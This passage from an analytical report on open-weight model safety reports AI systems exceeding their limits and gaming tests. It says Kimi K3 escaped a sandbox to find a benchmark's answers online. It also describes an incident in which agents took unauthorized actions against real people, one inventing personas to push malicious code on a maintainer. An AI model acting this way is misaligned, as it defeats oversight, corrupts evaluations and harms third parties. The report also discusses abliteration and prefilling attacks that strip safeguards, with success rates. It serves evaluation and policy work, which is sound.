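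### Attacks that avoid fine-tuning

Most of these defences are designed to resist fine-tuning, but someone with the weights can use another method. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested abliteration and prefilling on versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct protected by SEAM or TAR.

The table shows each model's MMLU score and how often it gave harmful answers on three sets of harmful requests, first without an attack and then after abliteration.

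| Defence | MMLU | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 13%, 85% | 5%, 97% | 7%, 97% |
| SEAM | 63.0% | 2%, 73% | 0%, 96% | 1%, 93% |
| TAR | 47.4% | 5%, 26% | 4%, 62% | 29%, 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration on two of the three sets. This makes sense, because its trap works through the gradients of harmful fine-tuning, and abliteration uses no gradients. Abliteration lowered the SEAM model's MMLU score by only 1.5 points.

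These success rates are high partly because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 edits on each request and counted a success if any of them worked, which also gave an automated judge 96 chances to make a mistake. With one edit chosen in advance, the success rate against SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails, 84% on AdvBench and only 8% on HarmBench. The HarmBench rate was 90% with five edits, which an attacker running the model locally can easily try.

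TAR looks stronger, but its results are inconsistent. The paper reports a 33% attack success rate on HarmBench in one place and 77% in another for what it describes as the same full search. In a separate experiment with the same base model, abliteration succeeded 83% of the time on BeaverTails, compared with 26% in the table. TAR's resistance may therefore depend on details of the set-up, much as Qi and colleagues found with fine-tuning.

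Prefilling was much weaker on these models, with success rates of 6–13% in most tests on defended versions. However, Kuo and colleagues used one stock opening, and Struppek and colleagues had found that the best kind of opening works far more often than a generic one. On a smaller, 3-billion-parameter SEAM model, abliteration succeeded 41% of the time alone and 80% with prefilling.

Kuo and colleagues also tried a remedy that simulates abliteration during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it reduced abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. When it was added to TAR, the success rates were 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning. On a small Gemma model, the remedy raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. So far, each defence mainly helps against the kind of attack its developers simulated.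 A conference version of the work, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, concludes that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment".

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, reached a similar conclusion with other models. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. One attack combined a hostile system prompt with prefilling, and the other removed refusal from the models' internal representations. Both attacks substantially increased harmful responses. The study recommends that developers test prompts, internal representations and weights before release. Because the models were small, the results give little indication of how well the same defences would work on the largest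 open-weight models.

### Whether raising the attacker's cost is worthwhile

Defenders can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing it burdensome. Qi and colleagues also allow that the defences they broke may still make attacks harder for some people. They compare the problem to certifying a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, and buyers find this useful even though they know the safe can eventually be opened.

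The computing cost is a weak deterrent. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* ran on two processors for 17 hours, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. If the cost rose in proportion to model size, the same attack on a model with 100 billion parameters would cost about $1,500. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the resources to run thousands.

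Their better argument is that the training data may be expensive to collect. Creating the WMDP datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material could be harder to collect than this fairly harmless substitute. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help. That would stop many people, though not the attacker with a seven-figure computing budget in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. The $200,000 probably overstates the cost of the training text alone, because it covered three subjects and also paid for test questions, which an attacker would not need.

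This argument supports filtering much more than the other two approaches. Abliterating a model takes only example requests, and ordinary text may be enough to reverse unlearning. Only filtering forces the attacker to find the missing knowledge, though a few relevant papers in the prompt may be enough for some tasks. The protection also weakens once anyone retrains the model and publishes it.

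## What tests through an API can show about releasing the weights

No safeguard in a model's weights has yet withstood every kind of tampering. Outside testers often can't try tampering before a release because they have only API access. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model until then. Independent tests during those 11 days had to go through a server the testers didn't control.

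### The lower-bound argument

Someone who holds the weights can send the model any prompt that an API customer can send. They can also leave out the filters, write the start of the reply and change the weights. Let A be the set of attacks open to an API customer, W the set open to someone with the weights, and H(a) the harm that attack a makes possible. If everything in A is also in W, then:

highest H(a) among the attacks tested ≤ highest H(a) in A ≤ highest H(a) in W

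A red team working through an API observes only the first of these quantities, and the other two can be much larger. If the team obtains seriously harmful help, the result counts against release, because the published weights could provide at least as much. The weights may still be dangerous even if the team obtains no such help.

The first inequality holds because nobody can try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) observe in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^104 such strings. The second holds because tampering and some other methods need a local copy.

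A harmful result from an API test can count against releasing the weights even after the provider has fixed the problem. FAR.AI reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that its testers got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards, and that OpenAI was able to mitigate the weakness before deployment. If a fix is made to a filter on the provider's server, it isn't included in the weights. A developer in that position who wanted to publish the weights would have to find out how the model behaves without the fix.

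The argument applies to the worst case, not to averages. A provider's system prompt might make a model more compliant than it is by default, and a fixed set of attacks would then succeed more often through the API than on a local copy. But the worst case would be at least as bad locally, because a local user who learned the prompt's wording could use it too.

It also concerns what is possible, not how many people could do it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they fill about 1,400 gigabytes, which would need ten processors with 144 gigabytes of memory each. On the day of release, far more people could use the API than could run the model themselves. This reduces the risk only modestly, since an attacker can rent processors or find a host that adds no filter.

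### When the service has something the weights lack

The argument fails if the provider's service can do something that a person with the weights cannot reproduce. A service may connect the model to search, a program for running code or a private database, or let it work for longer on each answer. An attacker can build some of this, and Moonshot made that easier by publishing the weights of Kimi K3 together with software for running it, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports. A private database is much harder to copy.

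A harmful answer may also come from a substitute model, like the one that answered some of the questions sent to Claude Fable 5. In that case, the answer is little evidence about the weights of the model under test. A tester who gets a harmful answer needs to know which part of the service produced it, and can sometimes find out by repeating the test with the tools switched off.

Even without tools or substitutes, the developer may publish different weights from those it served. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale through the API on 23 October 2026, with the weights due by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it did so by removing material on cyberattacks from the training. On Moonshot's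 own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the release version 81%.

If outsiders had tested the first version, their result would have been 9.5 percentage points too high for the second. Nothing in the reports suggests that Moonshot's API served a different version than it planned to publish, but an API customer could not have checked. The simplest remedy is for the developer to state that the two are identical and for someone to repeat a few tests on the published weights. A developer might also publish the weights at lower precision than it uses itself. Kimi K3's published weights are mostly in a 4-bit format, but Moonshot trained the model to work at that precision, which should limit any loss of performance.

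### Which results carry over

The table assumes that the service and the published file contain the same weights.

| Result of a test through an API | What it suggests about the published weights |
|---|---|
| Capability score, with no refusals or blocks | They are at least this capable, unless the model cheated or used something only the provider has |
| A jailbreak that worked | The same prompt will probably work locally, even if the provider now blocks it |
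| No jailbreak found | Very little |
| High refusal rate | The model may refuse direct requests, or a filter may have blocked them |
| Refusals removed by fine-tuning through the API | Similar fine-tuning will probably work locally |
| Filter performance | Nothing directly, but blocked answers can reveal that the model complied |
| Records of misuse | What some people try to do with the model, but not how many would do so unobserved |

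Capability scores are the most useful API results for judging what releasing the weights would make possible. If nothing was refused or blocked, the score reflects what the model did with the tools and effort the tester gave it, and a local user could do the same. Some API tests also run without the provider's filters. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute, as a trusted partner, can have developers switch off their cyber classifiers so that it can measure a model's full ability. Such a test comes much closer to measuring the weights than one that uses an ordinary customer's account.

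The bound can be very loose, however. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test, compared with 81% for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that comes after a model first learns to predict text. Further training could therefore have added a great deal of hacking ability to Kimi K3, whose weights had been public since July. Few attackers have Moonshot's computing power, training tasks or expertise, so most could not have made the same gain. A well-funded group might have made part of it, and no test of Kimi K3 as served would have measured that.

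A capability score can also be too high. Constantin reports that in August Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to find a benchmark's answers online. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) notes that the answers were freely available. Escaping and finding the answers shows some ability, but not the ability the test was meant to measure. Evaluators need to read the records of successful attempts before treating a score as a lower bound.

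Refusal rates measured through an API are a poor guide to how the released weights will behave. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused almost every direct harmful request, but *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports that prefilling the start of its response with one short opening got past its refusals in every threat domain tested. A refusal rate measured through an API that did not accept prefilled openings would have been accurate for that API, but almost irrelevant to the weights, because anyone running them can prefill a response.

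A prompt that gets a harmful answer through a guarded API should also work on a local copy with the same settings, because it has passed the filters and overcome the model's own refusal training. A failed search doesn't show that the local copy would refuse, since the filters may have blocked prompts that would work locally, or the provider may have closed the testers' accounts early.

The provider's logs can contain useful evidence about the model, even though filter performance is a property of the service. When an output filter blocks a harmful answer, the model has already complied with the request, and the provider can count these answers even though customers never see them. A developer considering release can therefore learn much more from its own records than an outside tester can from the replies. The count is a minimum because the logs do not show how the model would have answered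 the requests that the input filter blocked.

Misuse records are harder to interpret. They can show which harmful tasks people attempt, which helps testers choose what to test. But people who know a company is watching may go elsewhere or hide their purpose, so a low rate of detected misuse on the API is a poor forecast of misuse after release.

Tests of honesty and other behaviour depend heavily on the set-up, as Agarwal's two very different honesty scores for Kimi K3 showed. A good score shows how the model behaved in one set-up, but anyone with the weights can run it in another.

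### The British and American assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) faced this problem when they tested Kimi K3 after its launch as a service. They published their results on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers two tests.

The first was ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. It uses 41 flaws, all more recent than 2023. According to TechInformed, the benchmark grades progress across 16 capabilities, from reaching the vulnerable code to running any program on the target (arbitrary code execution).

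The second was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institutes gave Kimi K3 ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

The table includes the more precise ExploitBench averages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
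|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws for which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so in six or seven out of ten. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They add that the simulation had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that was put there deliberately.

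Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. That finding carries over to the weights better than any other in the assessment, because removing whatever safeguards the service had could hardly have made the model more willing. It also makes the scores easier to interpret, since no blocked tasks could have hidden some of the model's ability. The finding applies only to cyberattacks, and Agarwal later found signs that Moonshot's own endpoint heavily filtered biology questions.

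One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so even at five times that price, 20 runs would cost less than $5,000. However, the simulation had no defenders, and a real attacker might not get 20 attempts if defenders noticed the failures.

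For similar reasons, the zero out of 41 for arbitrary code execution is less reassuring than it looks. If the 41 results were independent samples from a larger set of such tasks, they would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 7% on that set. Further training or a better scaffold could also raise that rate.

### What the assessment left out

The institutes call their results preliminary. They ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they don't explain. The report does not include AISI's usual set of narrow tasks, which covers areas such as cryptography and attacks on websites.

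This affected CAISI's overall rating of Kimi K3. CAISI combines results from many tasks into a single scale. A rise of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would take it from a 50% chance to about 91%. Kimi K3's rating is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' ratings use a wide range of cyber tasks, so its margin of error is larger. Its rating would also be misleading if the model were unusually good or bad at attacking the one piece of browser software that ExploitBench covers.

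The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, which is the right way to compare underlying ability, but the public versions have the safeguards on. An ordinary attacker could therefore use the abilities that earned Kimi K3 its 32.2%, but probably not those that earned the American models their 76.2%. The gap in what such an attacker can use is smaller than the 44 points between those scores, and might even favour Kimi K3. We can't tell whether it does, because the institutes did not publish scores with the safeguards on. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that they also did not name the American models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison exactly.

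The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Claude. Those answers would have included few about hacking, since Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. This is speculative, as the assessment contains no evidence about the training data. If a lack of suitable training was the cause, more training could correct it. The results for K3.1 Pro fit that explanation, but they would fit others as well.

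### The missing retest

Moonshot released the weights as promised. AISI had said in July that it intended to test them once they were public, but neither institute appears to have published a retest. The two institutes updated their report on 12 August, more than two weeks after the release, and it still describes the earlier evaluation.

A retest would have let AISI check whether the published weights performed like the hosted model and run the tests that the hosting arrangement had ruled out. It might not have included tampering with the weights, because AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for which it made no special effort to draw out their full ability. AISI acknowledges that this probably led it to underestimate those models slightly.

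The closest thing to a later test came from Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported on 7 August that, according to the firm, Kimi K3 had escaped an AISI sandbox. The firm's chief executive said the model lacked the guardrails to prevent this and called it a very good hacking model. The article gives no scores and does not mention whether the firm ran the published weights itself. It supports the institutes' finding that safeguards did not interfere, but does not measure how capable the weights are.

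Evaluators who have a model's weights do not always run the tests that require them. In November 2025, after Moonshot had released Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured the model's ability in hacking, programming, science and mathematics, and how closely its answers followed Chinese government positions. CAISI did not report any attempt to remove the model's safeguards. For most purposes, the evaluation could have been run through an API.

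### Whether tampering predicts unseen prompt attacks

Che and colleagues tested how far results from prompts fall short of results from tampering, using the same models and measure for both. They applied eight methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make it unlearn hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65. Then they tried to recover the lost knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

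The table shows accuracy on WMDP-bio for the original model and for the best version from four of the methods. ELM trains a model to imitate one that knows nothing about the subject. Random guessing scores 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
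| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that circuit breaking had removed nearly all the knowledge, but fine-tuning could restore most of it. The prompt attacks were also stronger than many API customers could manage, since two of the five used gradients. TAR was the most robust, but it scored only 0.12 for conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original model, so it was hardly usable.

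Che and colleagues then asked whether tampering with a model can reveal how bad future prompt attacks might be. This matters for closed models too, because a provider can't test its service against attacks that nobody has invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack.

A stricter test used a private prompt attack from AISI, known only to the authors affiliated with AISI. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. This pattern isn't guaranteed, because a particular round of fine-tuning can do worse than a particular prompt. But someone with the weights can also use the prompt attack, so the worst case across both methods is never lower than with the prompt attack alone.

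Fine-tuning on biology papers gave a useful, cautious estimate of the worst case, but other kinds of tampering better predicted which models were most vulnerable to prompt attacks. Two mild kinds, deleting the 15% of weights that mattered least and fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, tracked the success of prompt attacks, including AISI's. The researchers used the results of four other attacks to predict each model's worst result under prompt attack. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering, a rise from about 59% to 69% of the variation explained. Tampering did not consistently help predict the average success of prompt attacks.

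The evidence is weaker for refusals. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine versions of the same Llama model, eight of them trained to resist harmful requests. Fine-tuning was more successful than the best of the five prompt attacks on all eight, but not on the ninth, which its developer had already trained to comply with everything. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of the five prompt attacks, which is unsurprising with nine models. They also tried Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. Its success correlated with that of tampering, but tampering was generally no more successful than Cascade. A strong enough prompt attack can therefore exceed the cautious estimate.

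There are other reasons not to rely on the figure of 64 out of 65. All the models descend from one model with 8 billion parameters, and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs, so there are far fewer than 65 independent cases. Success on WMDP-bio only weakly predicted results on AISI's own biology test once the researchers controlled for the models' ordinary WMDP-bio scores. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the attacks. The main text gives a limit of 16 training steps and 128 examples, but the appendix lists some attacks with 50 steps and 400 examples. Both are tiny by an attacker's standards, so the discrepancy hardly affects the argument.

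The study still makes a good case for tampering with a model before release, even when the weights will stay private. Tampering was not standard practice at the time. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of red-teaming Llama 2 and Llama 3, both open-weight families, do not mention it.

### From a local break to the guarded service

By the same lower-bound argument, if testers cannot get dangerous help from a model in a thorough local test that includes tampering, a service that offers the same model with no extra tools should not provide it either. A clean local result is therefore stronger evidence about the API than a clean API result is about the weights, although no local test is complete.

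A harmful local result is harder to apply to the API, and much depends on how the tester obtained it. Customers can send an ordinary prompt to the service unchanged, and it will work if it gets past the filters and the provider's system prompt does not interfere. Prefilling works only where the API allows it. Customers can't abliterate a model they reach through an API, and can fine-tune it only if the provider sells that service. A success with abliteration shows that the model has the knowledge and that only refusals and filters keep it from customers, but not that a customer can obtain it through the API.

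Suppose a local model complies with 60% of a set of harmful prompts, and the provider's filters would let 10% of the exchanges through. The success rate on the guarded service could be anything from 0% to 10%. It is 0% if the model refused in every exchange that gets through, and 10% if it complied in all of them. Multiplying the two figures to get 6% is right only if the filters are as likely to stop a refusal as a harmful answer, and a good filter is much more likely to stop the harmful answer. With filters this strict, we learn almost nothing about the service from knowing that the model complies 60% of the time locally rather than 90%.

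The 10% is not fixed either, because attackers can look for prompts that the filters miss. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that safeguards are improving, but that every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. A local break should therefore worry a provider even when its filters stop the original prompt, because the provider is relying mostly on those filters, and a gap in them would expose whatever information the model contains.

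AISI's July 2026 incident illustrates how hard it is to infer a guarded product's behavior from an unguarded test. AISI was running a hacking exercise with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

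AISI stresses that the models are not commercially available in that configuration, which is a fair reason not to treat 10 in 122 as the rate for ordinary customers. Customers also don't usually give models hacking exercises, and some of these exercises were misconfigured so that they seemed impossible to solve by permitted means. But AISI does not report running the same exercises with the classifiers on, so the incident can't show whether the classifiers would have stopped the agents. If a developer published the weights of models like these, anyone with the hardware could recreate the configuration.

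## Using test results in the decision to release

A thorough test may show that a model could help an attacker once someone has removed its refusals. The developer then has to judge how much harm publishing the weights would add, given what attackers can already get, and whether the benefits to everyone else justify that harm.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The absolute risk of a model is the harm people could do with it, whatever else is available to them. The marginal risk is the harm that the release adds:

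marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are public − expected harm if they are not

Suppose attackers would carry out 10 successful attacks a year with existing tools. If they had a new model, they would use it for every attack and carry out 12. The model's absolute risk is then 12 attacks a year, and its marginal risk is 2.

The best argument for using marginal risk is that withholding a model does not take away anything attackers already have. A developer who considered only absolute risk would have to withhold a model that merely matched an older one anyone can download. The public would lose the new model's benefits and be no safer. Tse and colleagues agree that a model adds little risk if its abilities are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere.

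The best argument for considering absolute risk is that each release raises the baseline. If ten successive releases each raise expected harm by 10%, expected harm grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A developer who compared each model only with the previous one would have approved all ten. Tse and colleagues warn about this effect and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. They also argue that acceptable risk depends on how well society can withstand the harm, so existing danger can be a reason for more caution.

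In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models a moving target. They add that OpenAI made the release decision without external oversight. OpenAI did have the final say, but METR reviewed the method beforehand.

The choice of baseline can also determine the conclusion. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. A useful test compares the new weights, with refusals removed, with existing open-weight models after the same treatment and with closed services with their safeguards on, because an attacker can get both.

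The two approaches work best together. A developer can measure how much dangerous capability a release adds compared with the models available now and with those available on a fixed earlier date. The second comparison shows the combined effect of many small increases. The developer can also set a limit on dangerous capability that applies regardless of how the release compares with other models.

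### The benefits of open weights

Independent research is one of the clearest benefits of releasing weights. Outside researchers found the refusal direction and broke tamper-resistant safeguards because they could examine and alter the weights. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model. AISI also relies on open weights for some of its work.

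Users of open models gain privacy and stability. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to the developer, and the developer can't change or withdraw the hospital's copy. Open models can also be cheaper. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that both solved every time, and estimated costs of $6.12 and $15.17 per task, respectively, based on the developers' advertised prices.

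Open weights also make people less dependent on a few companies. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). Tse and colleagues add that people can adapt open models to languages and professions that large developers neglect.

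It is less clear whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. Security teams can run a model on their own systems and use it to find flaws before attackers do. Zhang doubts that this is enough, because an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while defenders have to guard against every possible attack and can't fully trust current AI tools.

Benefits, like risks, need to be compared with those of existing open models. If those models already offer privacy and a stable version, the only benefit a new release adds is its improvement in ability. Counting all the benefits of openness but only the marginal risk biases the decision towards release.

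### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Its internal tests of models released from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

AISI gave each model 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, at four levels of difficulty. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also ran each model ten times on simulated networks, including The Last Ones, the 32-step attack it later used to test Kimi K3. It then looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counted the months between the two release dates.

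| Open-weight model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The range of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated network, because it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier.

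Safeguards had little effect on the scores. The refusals that AISI got past by repeating requests to DeepSeek V4-Pro were mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works).

The estimate is still rough. Only 8 of the 70 tasks were at expert level, and AISI considers the results from network simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of those simulations. A model that stalled may have lacked hacking skill or been unable to keep a long plan going. Because elicitation was limited, the true lag could be slightly shorter. The finding does not extend to biology or any other field.

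American government tests support the estimate for narrow tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 and that its overall abilities matched those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 soon came close. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Vonk (2026) summarizes their figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a harder set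 of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded.

Z.ai published the weights about two weeks after announcing the model on 14 August, so the lag behind Mythos Preview was less than five months. Closed models had improved by then. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026 that, in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 matched the newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws but scored 54.4% at turning them into attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

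### What the lag means for marginal risk

A short lag before another developer publishes equally capable weights can support the case for release. If the lag is two months, withholding the model prevents only about two months of misuse. The marginal risk of release is then roughly the harm done in those two months, however dangerous the model is in absolute terms.

Two months can still matter while defenders are repairing software. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If the weights had been public from the start, defenders would have had to find and fix some of those vulnerabilities before attackers could exploit them.

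AISI's figure measures how far open models trail closed ones, not how long the delay would be. The delay depends on how soon another open model of similar ability would appear, which depends partly on what developers decide. If each developer publishes because it expects the others to, that expectation will prove correct even if they would all have preferred to wait.

The lag also weakens the claim that a release adds nothing because a closed model could already do the same. Closed models already had GLM-5.3's hacking abilities by September 2026, but attackers could not get them without safeguards until GLM-5.3 was released. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and the same techniques did not work against guarded Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai and sells guarded access, but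 Z.ai's own scores support the finding that GLM-5.3 is highly capable.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no provider's log that could link the attack to it.

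### What developers report

Few developers have published tests of what their models can do after tampering. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for the most-downloaded 2025 model from each of ten leading developers on Hugging Face. Six developers mentioned removing unsafe material from the training data, though some gave it only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or the kinds of staged release the researchers looked for.

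Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release, though they acknowledge that developers may have run tests without reporting them. Their survey covers models released up to October 2025, so it is not evidence about Kimi K3, Gemma 4, Mistral Large 4 or Amazon's Ergo. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open includes no such tests, which suggests that reporting them had not become routine by October 2026.

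*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a broader survey, covering the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, a document describing the model, and 75.2% of the models had safety-specific fields. These fields often contained general warnings without explaining how the developer had tested the model or under what conditions its safeguards failed. More popular models were no better documented.

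Only 21.2% of the models referred to an acceptable use policy. Many also came with a standard open-source licence that grants broad rights to use and modify the model, which can conflict with such a policy. Even where a ban on misuse is legally valid, the developer usually cannot tell when someone has broken it.

### What official guidance and the Concordia framework ask for

The framework by Tse and colleagues is voluntary, but it is unusually specific about open weights. It asks developers to set lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, since most controls disappear on release. It treats testing under malicious fine-tuning as a necessary step, and recommends comparing the result with existing tools. The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

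- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously modified versions, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as staged release or access for approved users.
- **Red:** the model crosses a limit set in advance, and the developer suspends the release.

The green zone is a demanding standard because it covers modified versions of a model as well as the original. A less strict part of the framework recommends the most intensive checks for models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter ones for models well below it. Like marginal risk, this rule uses a baseline that moves, so a model that gets lighter checks in a few years could be more dangerous than the best model today. The framework also includes fixed red lines and reviews of the cumulative trend, which would reduce this problem.

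The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps providers comply with the AI Act. Tse and colleagues say the code calls on providers of open models with systemic risk to evaluate and adversarially test them, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This rule could cover a company that extensively retrains an open model, but it is hard to enforce against an anonymous uploader.

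In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to create a voluntary review of models before release and a classified process for testing their cyber capabilities. California requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk. Chae and colleagues point out that the disclosure rules on safety risks mainly cover models above a training threshold, which is 10²⁵ computing operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. Smaller models are largely exempt, even though an attacker may find a small specialized model more useful than a large general one.

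Chinese guidance puts more emphasis on the people who distribute models. According to Tse and colleagues, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, inform users of the risks and specify prohibited uses.

These approaches leave the hardest decision, whether to release the weights, largely to developers. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognized restricting their release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

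### Modified models in circulation

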